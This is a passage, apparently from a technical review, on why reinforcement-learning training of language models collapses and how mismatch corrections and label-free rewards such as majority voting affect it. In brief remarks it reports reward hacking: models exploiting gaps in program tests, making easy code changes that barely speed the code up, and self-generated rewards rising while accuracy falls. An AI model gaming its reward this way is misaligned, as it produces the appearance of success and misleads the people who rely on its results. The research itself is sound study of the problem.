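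The exact correction for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the trainer's probability is 0.1% higher for every token, the product over 10,000 tokens is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000, so one response could outweigh all the others in a batch. If it is 0.1% lower, the product is about 1/22,000. Errors of the same size in random directions mostly cancel and typically change the product by only about 10%.

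Applying each token's ratio separately avoids the huge products, but it corrects only the choice of the next token. It ignores any difference in how likely the trainer and the sampler were to write the preceding text. A single ratio can also be large. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 1% and the sampler gives it 0.01%. The token appears on average once in 10,000 samples, with a weight of 100. The weighted average is correct, but most batches don't contain the token, and the occasional batch that does produces a very large update.

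Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured these ratios in a trained model. Correcting with the full ratios raised the theoretical limit on the gradient's error more than twentyfold compared with no correction. Ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance.

### Limiting the ratio

Practical methods therefore limit the ratio, accepting some bias in return for less noise.

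| Method | What it does | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping (PPO, GRPO) | Stops learning from a token once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction | Loses the rest of that token's signal |
| Truncation | Replaces ratios above a cap, such as 2, with the cap | Gives too little weight to tokens that the sampler writes too rarely |
| Masking | Drops tokens whose ratios fall outside a set range | Loses those tokens completely |
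| Sequence-level rejection | Drops a response if its total mismatch is too large | Loses good tokens along with bad ones, and long responses more often |
| GSPO | Uses one average ratio for the whole response | Ignores differences between tokens |

Clipping is meant to limit how far the policy moves. In typical GRPO training, a token in a successful rollout stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 1.27 times its old value. The trainer usually recomputes that old probability instead of using the sampler's value, so the ratio compares the trainer only with its own earlier version. Clipping can therefore limit the effects of stale data without accounting for the mismatch between the trainer and the sampler.

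Alibaba's Qwen team developed group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) after its large models kept collapsing under GRPO. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, attribute the collapses to the token ratios. Importance ratios are meant to be averaged over many samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token at each position. They argue that the ratio therefore mostly adds noise, which builds up over long responses. Since the reward is for the whole response, GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If every token has become 0.1% more likely, this mean is 1.001 whatever the response's length. GSPO's limits on the ratio are correspondingly narrow, at 0.9997 and 1.0004.

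In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, GSPO trained stably and learned faster than GRPO, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Its drawback is that it treats an entire chain of reasoning as a single unit (*HISPO*, 2026). GSPO also may not need to multiply its updates by the ratio. When *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed that step but kept the clipping, the training curves mostly overlapped. With clipping limits as narrow as Zheng and colleagues', most of the ratios left after clipping are so close to 1 that multiplying by them changes little.

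### Where to put the cap

A fixed cap on the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. Suppose the trainer's odds for a token are three times the sampler's. If the trainer's probability is 0.9, the sampler's is 0.75 and the ratio is 1.2. If the trainer's probability is 0.1, the sampler's is about 0.036 and the ratio is 2.8. A cap of 2 changes only the unlikely token's ratio, although the odds differ by the same factor for both tokens.

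Yu and colleagues found that the size of the disagreement in odds hardly depends on how likely the token is. Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), therefore limits the odds instead. For a trainer probability p, the cap on the ratio is

1 + λ(1 − p)

With their setting of λ = 2.3, the cap is 1.23 at p = 0.9 and 3.07 at p = 0.1. They trained three models on school mathematics problems, with three runs per method, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests:

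| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncation at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Masking (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS came first on all three models, though its lead over masking was sometimes within the variation between runs. Average accuracy rose even without a correction, so these runs are better evidence of how well the models learn than of whether a correction prevents collapse.

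The corrections themselves can make training collapse. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 on Qwen1.5-MoE, the cap truncated about as many tokens as CIS did, but average accuracy fell to 8.9%, far below the untrained model's. Adding a lower limit to CIS raised small ratios and cut accuracy to 6.0%.

### Removing the mismatch

The zero-mismatch study tested whether mismatch alone causes collapse. It introduced VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit because it uses the same model code and always adds numbers in the same order. The study compared VeXact with vLLM, a widely used sampler, using one update per batch so that no data went stale.

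The mathematics scores at the start of this section come from the run with vLLM and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The training reward in that run also fell, from 0.574 to 0.255, after about 280 updates. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a mathematics score of 0.534. A model with 1.7 billion parameters showed the same contrast. Since only the sampler differed, this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause collapse.

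When the smaller model was then trained with GRPO, the reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and old probabilities recomputed by the trainer, it fell to about 0.40, partly recovered and finally dropped to almost zero. Using vLLM's own probabilities instead avoided the final drop, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. In that version the ratio is correct, but the gradient still comes from the trainer, and an update that makes a token more likely in the trainer may make it less likely in vLLM. In a short test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction in this way, compared with none under VeXact.

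Engineers might not notice the problem in time, because with recomputed probabilities, the usual measures of how far the policy has moved stayed nearly flat for the first 700 updates, while the reward was already falling. Truncating token ratios and rejecting the worst responses kept the reward close to VeXact's, but it is hard to know where to set the limits without a reference like VeXact.

### When the two programs choose different experts

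The mismatch is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. At each layer, a router scores the experts and picks the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can send the token through a different one.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the routers' choices in the sampler and trainer for Qwen3-30B-A3B. About 10% of the choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The paper's remedy, rollout routing replay, records the sampler's choices and makes the trainer use the same experts. It reduced the mismatch to nearly the level of a model without routers and slowed training by about 3%.

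They trained for up to 180 steps on mathematics problems, making either one or eight updates per batch:

| Model | Updates per batch | Method | Collapse | Best average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO | Step 120 | 48.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO | None | 66.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO with routing replay | None | 68.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO | Step 60 | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with truncation | Step 105 | 66.2 |
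| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with routing replay | None | 71.8 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO | Step 105 | 61.7 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with truncation | None | 69.2 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with routing replay | None | 70.7 |

In the run that collapsed at step 60, the two programs' probabilities eventually differed by a factor of more than 2 for over 10% of tokens. With routing replay, the share of such tokens stayed below 0.01%. GRPO also collapsed on software tasks and on another model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and routing replay prevented both collapses.

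### Errors that accumulate

Supervised learning works well on text written by a completely different model, so it is still puzzling that such small differences matter in reinforcement learning. Marek and Ryabinin attribute this to the sampler changing whenever the trainer does.

Suppose a policy chooses between two words, A and B, and both always earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives A a probability of 0.50, but rounding makes the sampler pick it 52% of the time. Without a baseline, the policy-gradient rule raises the log-odds of A by 0.5η whenever the sampler picks A and lowers them by 0.5η whenever it picks B. The average change is (0.52 − 0.48) × 0.5η = 0.02η, so the trainer drifts towards 0.52. It would stop there if the sampler were a fixed model, but the sampler copies the trainer's new weights, and rounding then raises its probability of picking A to about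 0.54, so the drift continues.

Subtracting the group's average reward would stop the drift in this example, but not in general. Partway through a response that is likely to succeed, the expected advantage is positive whichever word comes next, so the trainer still drifts towards the sampler.

Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, score centring, calculates the average push due to the mismatch alone and subtracts it, without using importance ratios. They tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B with increasingly coarse samplers. With an 8-bit floating-point sampler, even uncorrected training was stable. When the sampler also stored its working memory of the text in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 updates, while score centring reached 52% accuracy and truncation 51%. In the harshest test, score centring reached 30%, truncation 12% and every other method less than 5%.

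Removing the drift was enough to keep training stable, which is evidence against noisy ratios as the main cause of collapse in these runs. Drift could explain why some teams find 8-bit samplers safe while others see runs diverge at higher precision, because a mild mismatch would take longer to do damage. Marek and Ryabinin infer this from short runs with deliberately severe mismatch, so it needs testing in long runs with ordinary samplers.

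PPO's clipping failed with quantised samplers, but it prevented collapse when the data was stale because the sampler copied the trainer's weights only once every 64 updates. On this data, score centring worked best when combined with truncation or masking, because it doesn't correct for how far the trainer has moved since the rollouts were generated.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampler Replay* that training should improve the sampler, since that is the program people will use. Their method records the sampler's intermediate results at every layer, its output scores and its choice of experts. The trainer substitutes these for its own values, then computes gradients through its own operations. They prove that replaying only the output scores gives the same update as score centring. In the two-word example, the trainer would use the sampler's 0.52 in place of its own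 0.50, and the average push would be zero.

They also added trust weighting, which gives less weight to tokens whose intermediate results differ most between the two programs. Results from three runs per set-up were good but uneven:

- On school mathematics with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 4-bit working memory, score centring collapsed, with or without truncation. Sampler Replay kept improving.
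- On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 55.9% of test puzzles after 600 updates with Sampler Replay and trust weighting, compared with 45.6% with score centring.
- On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sampler Replay needed trust weighting to avoid collapse. It then matched score centring's final reward but took longer to get there.
- With data up to 63 updates old, both Sampler Replay and score centring failed on their own. Sampler Replay with trust weighting worked on both tasks tested.

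The threshold for trust weighting ranged from 0.3 to 0.0001 across these set-ups, so it needs retuning. Trust weighting also makes the updates smaller, so the trainer moves away from the sampler more slowly. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the method's success with stale data.

### Is rising entropy a cause or a symptom?

YSS and colleagues looked for a warning sign common to all collapses, rather than for a particular source of mismatch. They trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on mathematics and question-answering data, using settings they knew led to collapse. In all four combinations of model and data, entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed, which happened after about 160 to 600 updates.

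An update raises entropy when it takes probability from a likely token or gives it to an unlikely one. Changing the probabilities of two options from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.50. YSS and colleagues estimated this effect for every token and removed the updates that would raise entropy most, and all four runs stayed stable. When they also removed the updates that would lower entropy most, all four runs collapsed earlier than with no filter. On one dataset, Gemma3-4B collapsed after about 250 updates instead of 500. Training on fewer tokens therefore doesn't explain why the first filter helped.

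The experiment shows that limiting entropy growth can prevent collapse, but not that entropy growth starts it. The runs made four updates per batch, so some of the data was stale, and they were not compared with runs that used a matched sampler.

Rising entropy doesn't always lead to collapse. In Ma and colleagues' runs with routing replay, entropy climbed steadily after about 25 steps and training stayed stable. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) found sudden rises in entropy in small models trained as agents, and the reward sometimes collapsed but sometimes only levelled off. Falling entropy is the more familiar problem. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes it as common in GRPO training, and it also tends to occur when a model supplies its own rewards.

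Mismatch and entropy may also increase each other. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found the largest mismatches among low-probability tokens. As entropy rises, the sampler produces more of these tokens, which increases the mismatch and distorts later updates. Either mismatch or entropy could start the loop. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving extra weight to certain tokens in right and wrong answers for too long can itself cause mismatch and collapse. Such a loop would also help explain why Zheng and colleagues could not recover collapsed runs by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings.

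To tell whether mismatch or rising entropy causes the collapse, an experiment has to change one and hold the other fixed. Repeating YSS and colleagues' runs with VeXact and one update per batch would remove both mismatch and stale data. If entropy still rose and the reward still collapsed, neither would be necessary for collapse. Applying the entropy filter to the vLLM run that collapsed, without reducing the mismatch, would test whether mismatch causes collapse by raising entropy. Researchers could also raise entropy deliberately with a matched sampler to see whether that alone causes collapse. For now, the evidence favors mismatch as the starting point, because the VeXact experiment changed nothing else.

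### Which remedies have held up

Matching the two programs' arithmetic has worked most consistently. Training was more stable with VeXact than with vLLM on two Qwen models and a Llama model, and across several random seeds, although all the tasks were mathematical. Matching the arithmetic slows sampling and doesn't address stale data. Routing replay has worked on two model families and on mathematics and software tasks, but it applies only to mixture-of-experts models.

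How well truncation and GSPO work depends more on the set-up. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, truncation prevented the base model from collapsing but only delayed the collapse of the fine-tuned one. GSPO did well on Qwen3-30B-A3B in three separate studies, but training Qwen1.5-MoE with it did not improve accuracy.

Teams have used sequence-level rejection or masking on quite different tasks. *P1-VL* (2026) adopted it for a model that solves physics problems from text and images, but adopting it does not test whether it works. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, masking whole responses improved results by less than half a percentage point over no correction on each model.

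CIS and the entropy filter have each been tested mainly by the researchers who proposed them. Aghajohari and colleagues tested score centring independently and confirmed that it works on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they also found set-ups where it collapses. Sampler Replay has not yet been tested in a system that samples and trains at the same time.

A stable run can still stop improving. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) trained a model to write fast code for graphics chips over several rounds of feedback. Rejecting mismatched samples stabilized training, but performance still levelled off early. The researchers also hypothesized that the reward encouraged easy changes to the code that barely sped it up.

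## What happens when the model's own answers supply the reward?

Suppose a language model answers a mathematics problem eight times, and its final answers are 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 30, 5 and 18. Nobody has supplied the correct answer. Majority voting treats the most common answer, 12, as correct, so the three rollouts that reached it get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. Training then uses these rewards just as it would if 12 had come from an answer key.

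Rewarding a model based on its own answers often works at first, but later the reward tends to climb towards its maximum while accuracy falls. In the collapses described in the previous section, the rule that checked the answers stayed accurate. With majority voting, the reward comes from the same model that training is changing, so it can become less accurate as the model does.

### Votes and confidence as rewards

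Zuo and colleagues introduced this method in *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the test problems themselves, without seeing their answers. They report that the trained model can be more accurate than the starting model's majority vote, and nearly as accurate as a model trained on the same problems with the true answers.

A vote can help identify the right answer because mistakes tend to differ. If 40% of rollouts reach the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, a vote over many rollouts nearly always picks the right one. But if 40% of rollouts drop the same minus sign and only 30% are right, the vote will usually be wrong, and adding rollouts makes that error more likely.

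*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of a vote into chance and bias. A chance error occurs when a less likely answer wins the vote. If two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less likely one wins a vote of three rollouts about 43% of the time, and more rollouts reduce this error. Bias, where the model's most likely answer is wrong, is generally impossible to identify without outside information. Their method therefore addresses only chance, by making more cautious updates on questions where the vote depends heavily on which rollouts were sampled. It matched or beat the strongest earlier majority-vote method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

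Confidence rewards score each rollout by the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, rather than by a vote. The assumption is that a model is more often right when these probabilities are high.

### How a lead turns into certainty

A short calculation shows what majority voting does to a single problem. Let p be the current probability of the majority answer and x its probability after training. The expected reward is x, and a KL penalty of strength β charges for moving away from the current policy, so training maximises

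x − β[x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − p))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(x/(1 − x)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), and its new probability is

x = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and a starting probability of 0.40, the simplest form of sharpening raises the probability to about 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the sequence is the same whether the majority is right or wrong.

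The calculation measures the KL penalty from the latest policy in each round. If training measured it from the original model instead, p would stop rising at 0.64. Even then, a weak penalty would give little protection, since with β = 0.1, p would rise above 0.999 before stopping.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, Bingxiang He and colleagues turn the calculation into a theorem. If the majority answer never changes and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum above, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1. The remaining gap eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per update. That factor is e^(−1/β) only if every update reaches the optimum. When β = 1, this is 0.37, compared with about 0.94 if each update covers a tenth of the distance. The theorem's main statement requires only that the probability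 rise at every update, which doesn't guarantee convergence to 1 because the increases could become too small. The proof in the appendix adds the assumption that each update covers a minimum fraction of the distance.

He et al. checked the assumptions on four problems with 1,024 rollouts each. On one problem, the majority answer stayed the same throughout, and its probability rose from 13% to 39% in ten updates and to 99.8% in fifty. Their ordinary runs used only eight rollouts, so chance could still decide a close vote. The theorem covers only majority voting. They give a proof sketch for most confidence rewards, but it doesn't cover self-certainty, one of the rewards they tested.

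### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three competition tests, training on majority-vote answers at first matched or beat training on the true answers. The voted reward then kept rising while it became less accurate and the test scores fell. They tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts across five different rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

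The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Reaching the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
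| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer 0.00003, so the probability reward favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but rewards repetition, because once a sentence has appeared several times, the model is almost certain of the next copy, and every copy raises the average. Majority voting avoids both problems because it scores only the final answer.

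To see whether training ever corrects a mistake, the researchers also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 runs, training only strengthened the model's first preference, right or wrong. The model's answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the two that improved, the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's default answer was wrong.

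Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. With 600 updates in every run, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and training on 512 or more led to collapse. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repeats. Even when the researchers picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, scores on two competition tests rose. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing much else. With 512 problems, the policy moved about twice as far from the original model as with 32. Majority voting may therefore be safest for its original purpose, adapting a model to a small set of test problems. Training on the 40 problems of one competition improved scores on that competition and on another, without collapse.

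Surprisingly, training on wrong answers raises test scores. This may be partly because early gains come from learning to format answers correctly, an explanation that He and colleagues take from earlier work. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* instead examines whether the voting errors across a batch share a component. Errors add up over a batch if they push the parameters in the same direction, but largely cancel out if their directions are unrelated.

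The timing of collapse also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates, while a small Qwen model already trained on examples of reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout. He et al. propose testing which models are worth training by counting the updates until fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. As defined, the test needs true answers to measure the accuracy of the rewards, although the paper lists not needing them as an advantage.

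### How much is lost without true answers

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, trained three models for two passes through about 14,000 mathematics problems. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

| | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.3% | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| Entropy reward | 29.2% | 44.0% | 47.1% |
| Majority vote | 27.8% | 46.4% | 50.2% |
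| Two-stage vote | 31.4% | 47.4% | 50.9% |
| True answers | 31.5% | 47.8% | 53.5% |

With majority voting, the largest model gained about 60% as much as it did with true answers, but Llama gained only 12% as much. The runs lasted two passes, half as long as the most stable run in the previous experiment took to collapse, so the table may cover only the period when performance was still rising.

The two-stage vote is Du and colleagues' method for avoiding popular mistakes. The model answers normally, then a temporary copy takes one training step that makes its most confident tokens less likely and answers again. The winner is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. Suppose a wrong answer falls from 70% to 10% of the vote after the training step, while the right one rises from 25% to 30%. Their harmonic means are 0.175 and 0.27, so the right answer wins. The method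 works only to the extent that correct answers keep their vote share better than popular wrong answers do.

Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpeCal* that two groups of rollouts can have identical vote counts but very different internal activity. They use that activity to weight each group and each rollout, and improved on the strongest earlier label-free methods by 2.7 points on mathematics and 1.1 points on other reasoning tests. Another remedy is to drop questions on which the rollouts disagree too much. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), such a filter delayed collapse in an earlier experiment but did not prevent it.

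### Why more problems make collapse more likely

The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why 512 problems are more dangerous than 128. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that shared parameters explain the difference. Some parameters mainly affect one problem, while others, such as a general preference for a particular number, move all the answers the same way. With N problems, each problem's own parameters receive 1/N of the training signal, while a shared parameter receives the signal from every problem.

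Ding's model gives every problem two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem, v is shared by all of them and λ is the strength of the sharing. If p is the probability of + and the vote uses three rollouts, the average push on the log-odds is

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when + is ahead and negative when − is ahead, so each problem sharpens.

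Suppose the model favours + on half the problems, with log-odds of 0.5 (a probability of 62%), and favours − equally strongly on the other half. Their pushes on v cancel. If chance then moves v so that all the log-odds rise by 0.1, the + problems push upwards with a force of 0.067 and the − problems push downwards with a force of 0.047, so the shared bias grows. If the log-odds had started at 2 and −2, the same shift would have produced forces of 0.076 upwards and 0.084 downwards, and the bias would have shrunk. The bias switches from growing to shrinking at log-odds of 1.32, a probability of 79%, where F reaches its maximum of about 0.096.

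Undecided problems therefore amplify a shared bias until they have sharpened past 79%. Adding problems slows the sharpening of each one but not the growth of the bias, which then has longer to build up. The critical number of problems is approximately

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the initial bias that sampling noise creates, a is the initial strength of the problems' log-odds, and F* is the maximum of F. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. The batch size matters little because it affects only δ, which appears inside a logarithm.

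In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the threshold was about 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% well below the threshold, but well above it, every problem ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%. When Ding varied λ and a, the threshold ranged from 60 to 8,740 problems, and the formula matched it well with a single fitted constant. Models that started above 79% confidence never collapsed, even when most of them trained ten times longer. Ding chose λ and did not measure it in a language model, so the similarity between the 536 figure and the experiments in which 128 problems were safe and 512 were not could be a coincidence.

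Ding then tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The network had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version ran the network a second time with the two halves swapped and subtracted the results, so any parameter change that pushed all answers the same way cancelled out. This version never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared parameter back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse in this network.

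Predicting which runs would collapse was much harder. Ding predicted an average collapse probability of 0.46 from measurements of the initial network, but 71% of the 924 runs collapsed. The predictions ranked risky and safe runs fairly well. But they were right only 71% of the time about whether most runs of a given set-up would collapse, while always answering "collapse" would have been right 73% of the time. One network predicted to be almost perfectly stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The predictions were off partly because the sharing between problems changes as the network learns, though this does not explain that network's collapses. The theory has not yet been tested on a pretrained language model.

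A natural remedy is to reward the model for balancing its answers across the batch. In the small Transformer, a strong enough bonus stopped the network from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. Another shared direction became dominant, and the network learned an arbitrary rule that gave both answers equally often. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also traces collapse to shared parameters. Its remedy is to keep the majority-vote reward but block the update on the tokens of the final answer, so that training acts only on the reasoning before it.

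### How much exploration prevents it

Even on a single problem, sharpening can remove the correct answer from every rollout, leaving even a perfect checker with no correct answer to select. Designers often add an exploration term, which keeps probability spread over several answers, and set its strength by trial and error. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong the term has to be.

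Their simplest case has n possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another rollout agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength c pulls all the probabilities towards 1/n. If c is below 1/n, the policy almost always ends up favouring one answer. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it always ends up giving every answer the same probability. With ten answers, these boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. Between them, the result depends on the start. When the leading answer has probability M, below one half, and the others share the rest equally, preventing concentration takes

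c > n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

With ten answers, this is 0.18 if the leading answer's probability is 0.2 and 0.27 if it is 0.4, so early exploration can be weaker. But in this model, the policy either concentrates or has no preference at all.

A bonus for rare answers is more useful. Each rollout receives c times −log of its answer's share of the group. Near the end of sharpening, a typical informative group of G rollouts has G − 1 with the leading answer and one with another. The leading answer earns 1 − c·log((G − 1)/G) and the rare one earns c·log G. The rare answer does better when

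c > 1/log(G − 1)

For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.51 if the bonus enters the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. That division triples the leading answer's one-point advantage. A bonus added afterwards isn't tripled, so it has to be about three times as large, 1.55, to have the same effect. If the policy is still spread out, about 1.4 is enough.

Hwang and Hwang tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 competition-style problems. For half of the problems, the model's majority answer was wrong at the start. With no bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked ended with at least 95% of rollouts giving the same answer. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division cut that share to at most 2%, while adding the same bonus after the division left it at 62% to 77%, as the theory predicts.

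Preventing concentration did not make the model much better at the problems, though. With the bonus, at least one of 32 rollouts was correct on 71% of problems, compared with 56% without it. But only 36.5% of rollouts were correct on average, compared with 48.1% without the bonus and 35.4% before training. A separate model that tried to pick the best of the 32 rollouts was right on 56.9% of problems with the bonus, 52.6% without it, and 60.3% when the rollouts came from the model before training.

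Hwang and Hwang also proved that if an exploration term treats all answers alike, training on a single problem never changes the order of their probabilities. Such a term can keep the correct answer available, but it can't move it ahead of a wrong majority answer, which requires a signal that distinguishes right from wrong.

### What the guarantees cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It analyses a model that uses the log-probability of each response as its reward and retrains over several rounds. In this analysis, κ is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response, so κ is 100 if that probability is 1% on every prompt. A single round can fail badly when κ is large. For some hard problems, the chance that the most likely response still has a probability of one half or less after one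 round is at least of the order of √(κ/n), where n is the number of samples.

Several rounds are supposed to overcome this. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the chance that the top response ends with a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the starting value of κ, n is now the number of samples per round, and T is the number of rounds. γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up, and c is the lowest probability of a top response on any prompt in any round. The proof also assumes that the model can represent the best policy. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with T, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

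The bound supports that conclusion less well than it seems to. Because c also covers the starting model, 1/√c is never smaller than √κ₀. The term that remains is therefore at least as large as the term that shrinks with more rounds, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The bound is also weak for long responses. A 100-token response in which every token has a probability of 0.9 gives a κ of about 38,000, and each round would need far more samples than that.

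More importantly, the guarantee concerns only the probability of the model's most likely response. If a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, becoming certain of the wrong answer counts as success. Fu and colleagues call this result internal consistency, and the sharpening theorem predicts the same outcome. Self-rewarding improves accuracy when the model's most likely answers are already mostly right, and neither theory gives a way to check whether they are without outside information.

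### Checks outside the model

A program can provide that information. If the right answer has a probability of only 5%, majority voting would usually push it towards zero. Under the same formula with β = 1, a program that rewards correct answers would instead raise the probability to 13%, 28%, 51% and 74% over four rounds. But the model has to produce a correct answer before the program can reward it. At 5%, only about a third of groups of eight rollouts contain one, and the other groups provide no signal.

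Such checks are possible wherever an answer is easier to check than to find. Finding a formula for an integral can be hard, but a computer can test a proposed formula numerically at a few points. It can also run a program's tests, or use the proof checker Lean to verify a formal proof within seconds. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, trained on millions of mathematical problems that software had translated into formal language. He and colleagues argue that these checks avoid the ceiling on self-generated rewards because they stay equally reliable however much the model changes. They argue similarly for rewards from existing text, such as a reward for predicting the next word correctly, because the text doesn't depend on the model either.

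Their own experiment tests something weaker. They trained two small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In the main condition, the model judged its own solutions in response to a separate prompt, although a program could have checked the arithmetic. The accuracy of these judgements dropped after about 200 updates, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. Both models ended with higher scores than under an entropy reward. A model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to over 80%, but the smaller base model learned with only one of the two judging prompts tested. The result suggests that a model's judgement can be a useful reward when checking is much easier than solving, but it doesn't show that the judgement stays reliable on harder tasks.

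The evidence for truly external rewards is more direct. In Du and colleagues' comparison, training on true answers gave the best average score on all three models. In He and colleagues' main experiment, training on majority votes at first did about as well as training on true answers, then fell behind as the votes became less accurate. These comparisons show that an accurate external reward avoids the self-reinforcing errors of a vote, but they are too short to show how much it can improve a model. A program's tests can also be incomplete, and the model may then learn to exploit the gaps.

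## Can a model be trained to fix its own wrong answers?

People often ask a model questions they can't answer themselves, so there is no answer key to check its answers against. It would help if the model could find and fix its own mistakes. To test whether it can, researchers have a model answer a question, then prompt it to look for errors and answer again. This is called intrinsic self-correction because the prompt doesn't reveal whether the first answer was right.

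Asking a model to revise its answers often makes them less accurate. Reinforcement learning can make revision useful, but the published gains are modest, and a model that revises repeatedly can settle on wrong answers as easily as right ones.

### Fixing and breaking answers

A revision can fix a wrong answer or break a right one. Let a be the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, b the chance that a right answer becomes wrong, and p the accuracy before the revision. The accuracy afterwards is

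p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

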